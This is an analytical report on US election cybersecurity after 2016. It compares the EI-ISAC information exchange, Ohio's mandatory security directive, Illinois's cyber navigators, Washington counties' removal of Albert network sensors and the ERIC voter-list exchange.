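State technicians lacked the second and third steps in 2016. A county can notice something odd, but only someone with reports from many counties can tell that it is unusual. This is a mild form of central direction, because the centre's analysts decide which reports become warnings. The exchange also protected the people who reported. On Election Day 2018, while 225 federal employees followed events in a separate online room, EI-ISAC staff removed identifying details from members' reports before passing them on.

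The first step is the weak one, because an office with no logs, or nobody to read them, has nothing to report.

Urgent warnings were a small part of what members received. Of the 92 products the EI-ISAC sent in 2018, 52 were weekly news summaries, 22 were short explanations of a cybersecurity term, and 10 were alerts about fast-moving threats. EI-ISAC officials told GAO that they had sent 263 alerts by September 2019, but that total included the weekly emails. It is therefore a poor measure of how often the exchange had something to warn members about, though a reasonable one of how often it contacted them.

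### Signing up

At first, an office could join only after it and the Center for Internet Security had both signed an agreement by hand. Staff replaced the agreement with a checkbox on a web form, and the EI-ISAC credits the change for much of the growth that followed. The exchange had 364 members of all kinds by the end of March 2018, and all 50 states had joined by October. Local offices took longer, but more than 2,700 had joined according to a government council statement that Security Magazine printed in 2020.

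| Date | Local offices that had joined | Share of 7,997 offices | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2018 | 1,384 | 17% | EI-ISAC |
| November 2019 | 2,267 | 28% | GAO |
| 2020 | More than 2,700 | 34% | Security Magazine |

The total of 7,997 is CISA's count from September 2020, reported in DHS OIG's *DHS Has Secured the Nation's Election Systems, but Work Remains* (2020). GAO uses a total of about 10,300, which would reduce the last share to 26%.

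The inspector general's office reported faster growth than this, from 849 local members in its 2019 report to more than 2,300 in 2020. But the lower number was out of date when the office published it in February 2019, since the EI-ISAC had counted 1,384 two months earlier. Not all of the growth was spontaneous, as officials in two of GAO's eight states said they had encouraged or required their local offices to join.

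Coverage was uneven. By the end of 2018 every local office in seven states had joined, including those in Florida, where two years earlier the counties and the state had such different information. Six other states had no local members. Spear said the states where municipalities run elections were harder, and he thought they accounted for 4,000 to 5,000 offices. He suspected that many states were passing the EI-ISAC's material on to offices that had not joined, but he had no figures.

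The third of offices that joined may still have served a large majority of voters. The smallest offices serve so few voters that the 2,700 largest would serve more than 90% of the electorate. The members were not exactly the 2,700 largest, because some states enrolled every county regardless of size, but they probably tended to be larger offices. Few of the roughly 5,300 offices that had not joined can have been large.

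### Using it

Joining was free and took a minute, so membership is weak evidence that an office did anything differently. Records of the services that CISA delivered are better evidence. In 2018 and 2019 it provided continuous scanning, which checks an office's internet-facing systems for known weaknesses, 40 times to states and 161 times to local jurisdictions. It also carried out 20 full assessments of local networks, 44 remote tests in which its staff tried to break in from outside, and five tests of how local staff react to malicious emails. The most popular item by far was a poster, of which CISA delivered 1,202 to local offices, each describing the office's systems and the measures it should take to protect them.

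GAO cautions that the figures are for services, not offices, so one office may appear twice. Some offices also got similar help from their state's IT department or a contractor. But even if every scan had gone to a different office, CISA would have been scanning only about 2% of offices.

Offices took up services more readily when they required little work. The EI-ISAC offered to monitor members' public internet addresses and send a monthly notice of any weaknesses. Members only had to supply the addresses, and nearly half, about 700 organisations, did so in the first year. Around the 2018 election, only 120 local offices, fewer than one in ten local members, used the online situation room, where members shared what they were seeing. A likely reason is that in a small office, the person who would post there is also running the election.

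In August 2018, 44 states took part in a national simulation of an attack on an election, and 47 did so the following June. Officials in four of GAO's eight states had run exercises modelled on CISA's, or planned to. This was a useful form of decentralised learning because each state could adapt the exercise to its own counties. By early 2024, however, it had reached only a minority of local offices. In the *Local Election Officials Survey* (2024) by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, 36% of respondents said they had taken part in or led security training since 2020, and only 10% had practised an incident response plan.

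CISA would have struggled if many more offices had asked for its more demanding services. The inspector general's office examined 79 cybersecurity assessments and judged that CISA had completed 42 too slowly to meet the requesters' needs. In October 2017, one secretary of state requested a test of how staff reacted to malicious emails. CISA finished it in January 2019, two months after the midterm elections. As of May 2020, the agency had 132 field advisers for all 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, which would have been one for every 60 election offices if they had worked only with those offices. CISA could provide scanning more easily because it is automated, and it told GAO that it could start within 24 hours.

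Providing help "only for those who request it" therefore suited both sides. It reassured the secretaries of state and kept demand to a level CISA could nearly manage, but it also meant that an office had to know what to ask for.

### What small offices knew

The federal audits cannot answer that question, because neither team of auditors interviewed a small office. GAO spoke to officials from eight states and from three local offices, each the largest in its state, and says the results do not generalise. Seven of the eight states were very satisfied with CISA's work and the eighth was somewhat satisfied. For its 2020 report, the inspector general's office interviewed 37 of CISA's regional staff and 11 officials from the two national associations of state election officials. Nine of the 11 described a positive working relationship with DHS, and the other two gave no answer. This is good evidence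 that DHS had repaired its relations with the states, but even one of GAO's three large local offices found the EI-ISAC's emails too general to be useful.

In March and April 2023, the Brennan Center surveyed 852 local election officials online, from a list of 10,974, and weighted the answers to represent local officials nationwide. Its *Local Election Officials Survey* (2023) reports that 37% had heard of the EI-ISAC before taking the survey and 29% had heard of CISA's scanning service, both with a margin of error of about three percentage points.

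Five years after its launch, nearly two-thirds of local officials did not know that the national exchange for election offices existed. The true share may be higher, because about 8% of the people on the survey's list responded, and they were probably more interested in election security than those who didn't. The weighting can correct for the size of an office but not for this difference in interest.

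The 37% is also close to the 34% of offices that had joined by 2020. Perhaps hardly anybody outside the membership had heard of the exchange, or perhaps some member offices had a new clerk who did not know that a predecessor had signed up. In the 2023 survey, 12% of officials had started after the 2020 election, and 30% of them were aware of the EI-ISAC, though that group was small. When an official retires, an office can lose touch with the exchange and still be counted as a member.

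The Brennan Center surveyed 928 officials in February and March 2024 and later corrected a weighting error in the results. It did not ask about the EI-ISAC again, so the results don't show whether awareness of it had improved. In the corrected figures, 92% of officials said their office had done something since 2020 to make elections more secure, and 54% had introduced or improved cybersecurity protections such as individual logins. The Brennan Center did not ask where the offices got the idea for these changes.

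### What travelled well

The exchange worked best for indicators, as expected, since they are the easiest kind of knowledge to share. Members received alerts and could also consult an online collection of malicious addresses that the EI-ISAC maintained.

Checklists also spread easily, because a reader could use them without revealing anything. In February 2018 the Center for Internet Security published a handbook of 88 recommended practices. Its main author, Mike Garcia, had noticed that many smaller offices rely almost entirely on contractors for their computers and technical support, and suggested that they write the 88 practices into their contracts. This was a good way around the shortage of staff, because a clerk who works alone and cannot configure a firewall can still require a supplier to do it.

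Contacts between officials improved a great deal at state level. Officials in five of GAO's eight states praised CISA's staff for their expertise and for being easy to reach, and one state found the right person at a social media company through its contacts at the EI-ISAC. Local officials' contacts had improved less. In 2023 only 5% of local officials had a specific contact in federal law enforcement, compared with 83% in the local police or sheriff's office. Brennan Center (2025) reports that 94% of local officials coordinated with at least one other agency before the 2024 election, but many of those agencies were probably local.

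Officials thought better of governments that were closer to them. In the 2023 survey, 74% said their local government was doing a good job of supporting them, compared with 54% for their state and 27% for the federal government. Almost a third thought the federal government was doing nothing. Some of them may have been mistaken, because they worked in places that CISA had served for years through their state, but a clerk who believes this is unlikely to call the federal government first.

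### What did not

Classified information remained a problem even after officials had clearances. DHS gave 97 briefings to state and territorial officials and 193 to local ones before the 2018 elections. Officials in two of the states GAO reviewed found them helpful for context. Officials in two others said they had heard nothing that was not already public, and officials in one state learned of threats from the Justice Department's July 2018 indictment of Russian intelligence officers.

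CISA's own regional staff made similar complaints to the inspector general's office. Of the 37 interviewed, eight said the information was over-classified and seven said it was available from public sources. Five said officials who had attended a briefing could not tell their IT staff or county clerks what to fix, because those people had no clearance. Technicians therefore sometimes still lacked the context, as they had in 2016, when they received only the addresses.

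CISA could do little about this by itself, because only the agency that classified a piece of information, or someone with its authority, can declassify it. It found a partial workaround in the autumn of 2019, when two private intelligence firms gave online briefings open to any election official. The firms could speak freely because they work from unclassified material.

Offices also shared very little about their own failures. The legal protection from records requests removed one reason for keeping quiet, but break-ins were still embarrassing and a good account of one still took hours to write. None of the EI-ISAC's regular products in 2018 described how an attacker had got into a particular office and what its staff would do differently, although its response team had helped election organisations in five states. When more than 30 members met in New Orleans that April, they exchanged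 plans, guides and templates, and one state described its idea for a team of travelling advisers. The EI-ISAC called this one of the first times it had been used for "true peer-to-peer information sharing". Information mostly passed between members and the EI-ISAC rather than among members.

Alerts give other offices an address to block but leave out how the attacker got in, for example through a former employee's account that still worked. This is a loss for decentralised learning, because the cause is the part that most offices could act on.

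Suppliers were the third gap. They were reluctant to share weaknesses, which the Congressional Research Service says is common in other sectors too, and companies have commercial reasons for keeping a fault quiet. Fourteen private companies had joined the EI-ISAC as supporting members by the end of 2018, but the industry also had its own council and its own threat-sharing group, and participation in all three was voluntary. A fault in one company's product could affect hundreds of counties, and nobody could require the company to report it.

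### Fewer successful attacks, or more activity?

The Center for Internet Security has made the strongest claim for the exchange's results. Its *2024 was the Most Cyber-Secure Election to Date* (2024), published three weeks after the vote, said there were threats but "none succeeded". It reported that about 1,300 people had taken part in the Center's situation room, roughly twice as many as in 2018. They made about 50 reports, more than half of which concerned scanning or attempts to guess passwords. Other members blocked the addresses involved. A separate service that stops computers from connecting to dangerous websites blocked 138,782 attempts.

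The service has some value, because it lets members block an address within hours of another member reporting it. In the late summer of 2016, 20 states took several weeks to do the same. But the Center was praising a service that it ran and that needed a federal grant to continue. The blocked connections show that people in these offices click on bad links, as people do everywhere, and the Center did not say how many connections had been blocked in earlier elections. "None succeeded" may mean only that nobody had found a successful attack yet, since Illinois took weeks to find one in 2016.

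The federal auditors did not measure attacks. In 2019 the inspector general's office criticised DHS for having no metrics for its progress in securing elections. The next year the office declared in a report's title that DHS had secured the nation's election systems, but the evidence in the report concerns outreach, the number of assessments, and how pleased state officials were. Assessments rose from 134 in fiscal years 2017 and 2018 to 225 in the following two. The increase was probably useful, but a finding about security would need a count of break-ins or of weaknesses that offices had repaired.

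The quiet elections after 2016 are weak evidence as well, because attackers may have been doing something else. Two weeks before the 2018 midterms, Spear said the threat to elections looked much like the threat to the rest of state and local government. If so, election offices without the exchange would also have had a fairly quiet year.

Someone could have tested this by comparing states. At the end of 2018, seven states had every local office in the exchange and six had none, and CISA's scanners can detect unrepaired weaknesses from outside. Comparing the two groups over the next few years would have been an imperfect test, since states that enrol every office probably differ in other ways, but it would have given better evidence than counting emails.

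The nearest thing to a measured result comes from 49 of the 852 officials in the Brennan Center's 2023 survey, who said that CISA had scanned their office's systems. Ten had made every improvement CISA recommended, 19 had made many, 17 some and three none. By their own account, then, 46 of the 49 offices fixed something after CISA privately told them what was wrong. The reason officials gave most often for not making all the improvements was money.

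## Ohio's orders and Illinois's visiting advisers

CISA could help only the offices that asked. States have more power over their counties, and in 2018 and 2019 Ohio and Illinois used it differently. Ohio's chief election official sent all 88 county boards of elections a checklist with a deadline. Illinois hired advisers to visit its 108 local offices and gave federal grant money only to offices that let them in.

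### Ohio's 34 requirements

Ohio first tried to persuade counties to improve their security. In May 2018 the Department of Homeland Security (2018) noted that Jon Husted, then secretary of state, was pushing them to join the EI-ISAC and sign up for federal scanning and tests with fake malicious emails. His successor, Frank LaRose, made security measures compulsory on 11 June 2019 by issuing Directive 2019-08, which listed 34 requirements that every county board of elections had to meet by 31 January 2020. The requirements covered physical security, background checks, websites and email, network defence, and training, according to the Franklin County Board of Elections' *Franklin County Successfully Completes LaRose Directive to Boost Election Security* (2020).

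WKTN, a local broadcaster, published the main items. Among other things, each board had to:

- install a sensor that raises an alert about suspicious network traffic, and a logging system that LaRose compared to a flight recorder
- check the criminal records of permanent staff, and of contractors who do sensitive work
- adopt an email system that helps staff tell whether a message really comes from the sender it names
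- ask DHS, by 19 July, for four services, including a remote attempt to break in and an on-site search for intruders already in the network.

Boards also had to move their websites and email to addresses ending in .gov or .us.

The item on DHS services specified what offices should ask for, which voluntary help had not done. But if all 88 boards asked for four services each, CISA would receive 352 requests, and it was already slow to deliver its more demanding services. A board could meet this requirement by sending the request, even if it never received the service.

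LaRose's orders came with money and help. The Associated Press' *Ohio Elections Chief Orders Security Upgrades for 2020* (2019) reported that up to $12 million in federal funds was available, and the eventual figure was $12.8 million, according to the Galion Inquirer. Each board could receive $50,000, and whatever small counties left unspent went into a pool for large ones, as The Business Journal's *How Secure Are Ohio Elections Boards?* explains. LaRose's office also ran daily webinars, telephoned the boards every day and made dozens of site visits.

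Wood, Miami and Hocking counties had volunteered to try the checklist a few weeks before LaRose issued it. Strumpf's model rules out this kind of trial for a central authority. A few weeks is too short to learn much about whether a defence works, but long enough to find out whether a county can install it.

### Eighty on time, and one in trouble

The Toledo Blade (2019) reported that 36 boards were behind in early December 2019. Eight weeks later, only eight were behind. Seven of these had minor items left, and LaRose expected them to finish before early voting began in February.

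The eighth was Van Wert County, which LaRose placed under administrative oversight, with weekly reports to his office. The board said it had met 84% of the requirements, according to Mosier's *Elections Bd. on administrative oversight*. LaRose's office said the board had "failed to accurately and honestly report implementation progress". LaRose also called for a Coshocton County board member to resign, saying the member had refused some of the changes, including moving the board's email, according to Governing's *Ohio Wants Election Security, 8 Counties Missed Deadline*.

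Some counties were late for practical reasons. Trumbull County had bought new desktop computers and still had to apply the rules on passwords and two-step logins to them. It was one of three counties whose suppliers caused difficulties, according to The Business Journal's *Counties Complete Security Directive, Prep for Primary*. Its deputy director said the board had followed every part of the directive it directly controlled. In Columbiana County, which met the deadline, the director said the most important result was that the elections office had reconnected with the county's IT department. In 2016, warnings had stalled between technicians and election officials.

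Ohio's work continued after the deadline. In July 2020 LaRose added technical help for counties and a service that blocks malicious websites, according to NBC4, and his office planned another $25,000 for each county to maintain compliance (Ohio Secretary of State, *OH 20ES Program Narrative*). StateScoop reported that by May 2025 LaRose was on his sixth directive and was asking the state for $10,000 per county because federal money was no longer dependable. LaRose said that "threats change daily" (McGowan, 2025, *Ohio election security*), and the 80 checklists completed in 2020 record compliance at only one point in time. Under a directive that came with a $10,000 grant for each board, the state will continue to audit the boards routinely, according to Hometown Stations. Audits are a better way to find out whether the boards still comply than asking them.

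### Illinois's navigators

Illinois lost voter records to an intruder in 2016. Two years later its legislature ordered the State Board of Elections to set up a "Cyber Navigator Program" and to spend at least half of any federal election grant on it. The first grant was $13.2 million, according to the board's *2018 HAVA Election Security Grants Program Narrative and Budget Submission* (2018).

The navigators are security professionals who work for the state's IT department. Illinois divided its offices into four zones, with two navigators for each zone and a ninth to lead them. They visit each office, assess its risks and recommend changes. Two managers, one at the elections board and one at the state police's intelligence centre, collect incident reports and pass on warnings. In September 2018, two months before the midterm elections, the state was still hiring the nine navigators, according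 to Capitol Fax's *Just 25 percent of local election commissions have fully signed on* (2018).

An office that joined had to use a state-run network that monitors traffic for attacks, or agree to move to it. It also had to register with the EI-ISAC, report incidents, have at least one person complete training every year and let the navigators assess it. In return it could apply for at least $10,000, with more available to offices serving larger populations.

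The elections board calls the programme "100% volunteer based" in its application for an award from the Election Assistance Commission. Offices could refuse, but the Illinois Administrative Code's *Participation in Cyber Navigator Program* denied 2018 grant money to any that had not certified by 15 March 2019 that they were taking part. All 108 offices eventually joined. Some took longer than others, according to Ford, the state's chief information security officer, and the board sent people to county boards and conventions to persuade them.

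By 2021 the Illinois programme cost between $5 million and $5.5 million a year, or about $50,000 per office, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Facing Foreign Election Foes, States Hire ‘Cyber Navigators’* (2021). In the 2018 plan, nine advisers cost $1.4 million for the first year, while network connections, at $1,500 a month per office, would come to nearly $2 million a year. Ohio's $12.8 million works out at about $145,000 per county, so three years of the Illinois programme cost roughly as much per office as Ohio's first round of upgrades. Planners expected to need only five staff in the second year, but a newsletter from October 2020 still lists nine.

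### What the advisers carried

Each office met its navigator monthly and reported anything suspicious, such as a malicious email. Nobody in Illinois had tracked such incidents before August 2018. The managers also surveyed every office about its suppliers and equipment, so that after an incident they could look up which other offices used the same product and call them. When the GRU broke into VR Systems in 2016, warning customers was left to the company.

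In May 2019, weeks after Mueller's report came out, the programme's newsletter described how the GRU had disguised its emails to Florida officials as messages from an equipment supplier. It also shared a guide to writing security requirements into contracts, which staff had brought back from a national conference. The October 2020 issue mentioned an Illinois county whose office was shut down after a phishing email led to ransomware, malicious software that locks files so that attackers can demand payment. Protective software had helped the county recover, and the newsletter offered the same software to every office for free. The board later counted more than 2,500 copies in 74 offices.

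That account took a couple of sentences and left out the county's name, but it gave the cause, the damage and the remedy. None of the EI-ISAC's regular products did that for any office in 2018. The newsletters also introduced the navigators, describing one as a semi-professional blues musician who always carries a harmonica. These introductions probably helped security more than it might seem, since a clerk is more likely to phone somebody familiar.

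Visiting gets expensive when there are many small offices. Illinois has about 13 offices for each zone navigator. Massachusetts has 351 towns and five regional navigators, or about 70 towns each, so a navigator who met with every town monthly would have more than three meetings a day. About 80% of the towns took part in 2021. To match Illinois's ratio, Michigan would need more than 110 navigators for its 1,520 cities and townships, and the country would need about 580 for its 7,834 local offices. At the 2018 rates, those 580 would cost about $90 million a year. That is a lot for a programme that would have to continue indefinitely, though Congress gave the states $380 million for election security in 2018 alone.

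### A known minimum, and the reasons it fails

Orders suit measures, such as using a .gov address, that the central office already understands, that mean the same thing in every office, and that someone can check remotely. Ohio put all 34 items in place in 80 counties in under eight months, while Illinois, which started a year earlier, took until at least March 2019 just to sign offices up.

Mahoning County had a different problem. The elections board shared a building that had, its director said, "so many entrances". Even with the doors locked, someone could jump over the service counter and get to the computers. State officials couldn't have anticipated that counter in a checklist, but their directive revealed the problem because it required a physical assessment and DHS sent someone to look. Ohio's order was most useful here because it made the county accept an outside inspector.

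The two states also gave offices opposite incentives for admitting weaknesses. In Ohio, a board that admitted a gap risked oversight, and one board was accused of hiding its gaps. In Illinois, an office had to let a navigator examine its security to get a grant, and the findings guided what it bought, so admitting a weakness was a way to get money to fix it. A navigator therefore comes close to being the one trusted reader that an assessment of weaknesses needs.

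LaRose's office would not name the counties furthest behind in December 2019, or specify the items still missing in February, because an attacker could have used either list. That was sensible, but a county with Trumbull's supplier could not learn from Trumbull's delay unless the state told it. A navigator can describe the problem at the next office without saying where it happened. Bill Ekblad, Minnesota's first navigator, told Pew Charitable Trusts that if one county gets a malicious email, others have probably had a similar one.

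The claim that navigators carry working practices between offices still rests mostly on their job description. The newsletters show that warnings and one remedy circulated, but they do not describe a routine that failed in one office, was changed, and then worked in the next. Hayek's "man on the spot" would most want to hear about a case like that.

### What anybody measured

Neither state established whether its method led to fewer successful attacks. Ohio counted completed requirements, while Illinois counted members. Ford called getting all 108 Illinois offices to join arguably the most important measure, and suggested that the state could later count use of training materials, money spent on upgrades and attacks stopped. The elections board says its upgrades caught "hundreds of malicious attacks" and that some would surely have succeeded otherwise, but it made these claims in an application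 for an award. Every Illinois office had a risk assessment. Repeating the assessments with the same scoring would have shown whether offices improved, but neither Ford nor the board's application reports a second round.

The closest thing to an outside measurement concerns websites. Only a verified government can get a .gov address, so the ending helps voters tell a real election site from a fake one. The security company McAfee checked county sites twice in 2020, first in 13 states for its *U.S. Battleground County Website Security Survey* (2020) and then in all 50 states in September.

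| Websites that McAfee checked | When | Share using .gov |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio counties' main sites | January 2020 | 19.3% |
| Ohio counties' election pages | January 2020 | 76.1% |
| Ohio counties' election pages | September 2020 | 87.5% |
| Illinois counties' election pages | September 2020 | 13.7% |
| All states' county election pages | September 2020 | 19.8% |

Ohio scored its counties at 100% for secure websites and email in its own report card. Counties with .us addresses, which the directive also allowed, probably explain the difference. Boards that could not move their sites could use a page on the state's domain. McAfee's example of such a page belonged to Van Wert, the one county in trouble.

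The table compares the two states on website addresses, which Ohio's orders covered, while Illinois put its effort into a shared network and risk assessments. Ohio's lead, 87.5% to 13.7%, therefore doesn't show that orders work better than visiting advisers.

The states also differ in far more than method. Ford calls the Illinois system "strongly decentralized", and its counties range from Cook, with more than 5 million residents, to four with fewer than 5,000 each. A recent break-in had focused Illinois officials on security. LaRose could give county boards orders and put one under supervision, while the Illinois programme had to persuade its members. Each state also used some of the other's method, since Ohio made site visits and Illinois set conditions. The gap between the two states therefore cannot show which method is better.

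The first two rows of the table avoid most of this difficulty because they compare the same 88 counties in the same month, with the same neighbours, budgets and local politics. The directive covered the counties' election pages but not their main sites, and the election pages were about four times as likely to use .gov. Counties also had an easy alternative on the state's domain, which must account for part of the difference, so the result is evidence for an order that comes with help rather than for an order alone.

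Adoption was much slower when offices received advice but no order. In 2021 the federal government waived the $400 fee for a .gov address. A quarter of election websites nationwide used one in 2022, and 31% did in 2024, according to Route Fifty's *Elections offices slowly turn to .gov domain in the fight against misinformation* (2024). The surveys counted somewhat different sets of sites, but that can't explain a gap of more than 50 points.

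### Who copied whom

By August 2021 at least seven states had navigators, including Ohio, which also had its checklist, and Massachusetts, whose officials said programmes elsewhere had inspired theirs. When the Illinois team spoke at a national conference in 2019, people from other states asked for details so that they could set up something similar. Virginia's planners studied Florida and Illinois, which hired professionals, and decided to use students instead, according to Government Technology (2024). CISA wrote the *Election Security Navigator Guidebook* for states that wanted to start their own programmes.

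Illinois may not have been the first state with navigators, although Pew Charitable Trusts calls it that. The Department of Homeland Security's notes show that Florida's governor had already funded some by May 2018, before the Illinois law took effect in June. Both states may have taken the idea from the Government Coordinating Council, which recommended navigators to the states that year, and then worked out how to run them.

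There is less evidence that other states copied Ohio's order. LaRose called it a model for the nation and McAfee urged other states to consider its approach to websites, but neither named a state that had adopted the checklist. Other states were already using or planning some of the same measures. A year before the directive, Florida was putting sensors in every county election office and requiring training statewide, and Washington state planned to help its counties first and audit them afterwards. An order is also harder to copy than an adviser program, because it requires a chief election official with the power to issue it.

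Strumpf's theory predicts that states will wait for someone else to pay for an experiment. Several states acted within three years here, but this is a weak test of the theory because federal money paid for most of the work. Illinois had to add only 5% to its 2018 grant. The states that copied Illinois also had no results to go on. When they approached it in 2019, its programme was less than a year old and could show only that offices would join. This was still better than copying a law along with its typographical errors, since Virginia and Massachusetts both adapted the design to fit. But the states learned from each other how to run navigators, and very little about whether navigators work. Rhode Island has at least raised that question early. Its request for a contractor to design a navigator programme, posted on BidNet Direct, includes ways to measure the programme's effect.

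### Exercises as a way of copying

Security knowledge also passed between states through a university. Harvard's Belfer Center set up the Defending Digital Democracy project, which former Pentagon official Eric Rosenbach directed with the former campaign managers of Hillary Clinton and Mitt Romney. The project published security handbooks for election officials and ran tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an invented attack together as it unfolds.

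DHS notes from May 2018 list a two-day conference in Illinois that June, with a Belfer exercise on the first day and a six-hour training session on the second. DHS, the Election Assistance Commission and the Center for Internet Security were supporting the exercise. A year later the Illinois programme was preparing its own tabletop conferences for each region. West Virginia used the Belfer material to check its state systems and train local officials. Many states held spin-offs of the Belfer exercises with DHS, according to the *Election Cybersecurity Initiative Guide*.

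Exercises are easy to share between states because every office can use the same script and work out its own answers. Officials in two states can face the same invented ransomware attack, and one group may discover that nobody has the supplier's phone number while the other finds that its backups are on the infected machine. Exercises thus spread working practices without requiring offices to describe actual break-ins, which they had been too embarrassed to do.

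The states then asked for a version they could adapt for their counties, and CISA published a 58-page kit. Matt Masterson, one of the agency's senior advisers, described it to StateScoop as a "tabletop in a box". It covered ransomware, stolen data, disinformation and attempts to corrupt voting equipment. Even so, few local officials told the Brennan Center in 2024 that they had practised a response plan.

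## Three programmes that lost trust: network sensors, voter-list matching and flagging false claims

Ohio ordered its county boards of elections to install network sensors. Washington State offered its counties the same kind of sensor for free, but by early 2022 two counties had removed theirs and a third had declined to install one. Two bigger programmes lost trust around the same time. Nine states left the Electronic Registration Information Center (ERIC), an exchange that helps states find outdated entries on their voter lists. CISA stopped passing election officials' reports of false claims to social media companies, and a lawsuit partly about that practice reached the Supreme Court.

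People distrusted these programmes for three reasons, which they often did not distinguish. Some distrusted how the central body used the data, because they could not tell what it did with them. Some distrusted the motives of the people who ran it. Others thought it was acting outside its proper role, even if it acted honestly.

### How an Albert sensor works

The Center for Internet Security has run a monitoring service based on devices called Albert sensors since 2011 and expanded it quickly after 2016. In autumn 2018, 31 states and 61 counties had sensors, according to AP's *After 2016 Disaster, States And Feds More In Step On Election Security* (2018). Four years later, the country had more than 900 sensors, according to Michigan Public's *Some Republicans in Washington state cast a wary eye* (2022).

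A sensor protects a county in four steps:

1. Technicians connect the device to a tap inside the county's network, where it can watch the traffic go by.
2. The device compares that traffic with indicators from known attacks, such as hostile internet addresses.
3. When it finds a match, it notifies the Center's operations centre near Albany, New York.
4. Analysts there review the traffic and, if they think the threat is credible, alert the county immediately.

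Geoff Hale, who led CISA's work on election security, compared this to checking the licence plates of passing cars against a list. A spokesman for the Center told The Spokesman-Review (*Ahead of election, Lincoln and Ferry counties resist urging*) that the sensor monitors only metadata, meaning information about a connection, such as where it comes from. He said it could not inspect or alter the content.

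The sensor cannot recognise an attacker whose address is not yet on the list. Bob Stasio, a former National Security Agency supervisor, told AP that a more sophisticated intruder would be very difficult to detect. The sensor also cannot block anything, so the county has to act on the warning.

In an average month the Center investigated more than 25,000 alerts, or about 28 for each sensor. Without its analysts, a small county would have had to judge almost one alert a day by itself.

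Much of the benefit of the sensors went to other offices. Noah Praetz, then elections director for Cook County, Illinois, said the sensor "doesn't offer a specific defense" but offers "the potential for information". John Gilligan, the Center's executive chairman, said the sensors were valuable because they gave "visibility to us, to DHS". Sensor data also helped federal analysts trace the 2018 probes of Vermont's voter database to Russian addresses. This helps the country but gives a county of 7,000 people little reason of its own to take part.

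### Why three counties said no

Lincoln County, a wheat-farming area in eastern Washington, agreed to have a sensor installed in autumn 2020. Soon after it went in, ransomware crippled the county's systems and took months to clear up. The sensor raised no alarm, and Rob Coffman, a Republican county commissioner, said, "This Albert sensor didn't do a damn thing about it."

When Coffman began researching the sensor and the Center, he learned that the county's IT director had been wary of the device but had felt pressure from the state to install it. The IT director in neighbouring Grant County had refused one because it might become a weak point in his network. Coffman also found that in 2018 the Center had briefly worked with another nonprofit, which a conservative website linked to left-leaning groups. Lincoln County ended its agreement in late 2021, after 13 months.

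Coffman shared his findings with the county Republican Party. Its chair, Mary Blechschmidt, then sent a two-page memo to fellow Republican chairs. She asked why any county would give a nonprofit round-the-clock access to the data on its network, and noted that one of the Center's founders had worked in the Clinton and Obama administrations. Thirteen days later, on 14 February 2022, the three commissioners of Ferry County voted unanimously to remove their sensor. Nathan Davis, who proposed the motion and has a background in IT, quoted from the memo at the meeting.

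This was fast, decentralised learning. One county told others about a defence that had failed, which hardly any EI-ISAC member had been willing to do, and a second county acted on the story within two weeks. But nobody checked the story as it spread, and people added claims about the Center's politics that were unrelated to the ransomware.

Coffman was right that the sensor had missed the attack. He also said the virus was already known. That is compatible with the Center's explanation that the sensor recognises only known hostile addresses, because a known virus can arrive from a new address. Matt Blaze, a computer security expert at Georgetown University, argued that the attack showed why counties need defences like the sensor, but this is a weak argument because Lincoln County already had one. Vicky Dalton, the auditor who runs Spokane County's elections, gave a better answer by comparing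 the sensor to one brick in a wall.

The claims about politics were much weaker. The federal government had expanded the programme under President Trump, and Kim Wyman, the Washington secretary of state who brought the sensors to the counties, was a Republican. In summer 2022 Ohio's Frank LaRose, also a Republican, told a congressional hearing that every county board should have one.

The complaint that outsiders could not check the programme was hard to answer. An opinion article in The Odessa Record (2024) pointed out that a county has no control over where the data goes or who sees it, and that the public cannot use freedom-of-information laws to request records from a nonprofit. When the Center said it monitored passively, Coffman asked, "We're going to take their word?" The question was fair, because the confidentiality that protected offices' reports also left a suspicious commissioner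 with nothing to inspect.

Davis objected most strongly to the sensor's scope. It watches the whole county network, including the courts and every other department, so he considered it a matter for the commissioners rather than the county auditor, who runs elections. He said a lot of commissioners had no idea the sensors were on their networks. The state had worked through election officials and missed some of the people responsible for the networks, the reverse of the mistake made in 2016.

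### Persuasion, money and then a law

Steve Hobbs, the Democrat who had succeeded Wyman, suspected a misinformation campaign. His office held an online meeting for county officials, where he and Wyman spoke, and sent county auditors talking points. He thought this quick response had stopped the false stories from spreading, and he may have been right. In August 2022 the Center said the Washington counties were the only ones in the country to have disconnected their sensors.

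None of this changed the minds of the three counties. Davis said he was open to reinstalling the sensor if he had more information, but he wondered why anyone cared about a county of just over 7,000 people, asking, "Why the hard push?" The answer was that Ferry County's sensor would help other places more than it helped Ferry. Matt Masterson, formerly of CISA, came close to saying so when he told NPR that a county that pulls out reduces what the whole country can see.

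Lincoln County replaced its sensor with monitoring from a private company, Carbon Black. The county had to pay for the new monitoring and lost the warnings from other places. Coffman said the difference was that the commissioners had chosen the company. Fear of outsiders seeing the county's data doesn't easily explain his decision, since another outside company now monitored the network.

The state then let counties that installed the sensor apply for up to $80,000 in election security grants, according to The Daily Beast's *Conspiratorial Counties in Washington State Refuse to Update Voting Machines*, but Grant, Ferry and Lincoln still refused to install it. Next, Hobbs backed a bill to make the sensors compulsory. Murphy reported in the Sequim Gazette that 36 of the 39 counties already had them.

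The law took effect on 6 June 2024. It requires county auditors to contract exclusively with the Center for their sensors, according to Newstalk 870's *WA Office of Secretary of State to Fund Cybersecurity Membership*. Madsen complained in *Rebuilding trust in election integrity* that counties that choose another system cannot get election security grants. Coffman had already told reporters that state pressure made him more suspicious, and had accused the secretary of state of "doxxing" counties over their security, according to Government Technology. The law gave the commissioners no new way to check what the sensors did, and it ruled out any alternative they might have trusted more.

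### ERIC, an exchange with no federal hub

ERIC is a good test of whether the Washington case reflects rural conservatives' distrust of anything connected to the federal government, because no federal agency runs it. *What is the Electronic Registration Information Center (ERIC)?*, a League of Women Voters blog post by McGee, Senecal and Ambrogi, explains that state election officials run ERIC, states choose whether to join, and members pay for it.

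When a voter moves from Ohio to Pennsylvania, she may register in Pennsylvania without telling Ohio, so Ohio's list still includes her. No state can solve this problem alone. Since 2012 ERIC has compared its members' voter lists with one another and with their motor vehicle records, according to Route Fifty's *States Abandon Access to Shared Voter Registration Data* (2023). A new Pennsylvania driving licence that matches an old Ohio registration suggests a move. The same software can find people who have died, are on two lists, or appear to have voted in two states. ERIC reports the matches and the states decide what to do about them.

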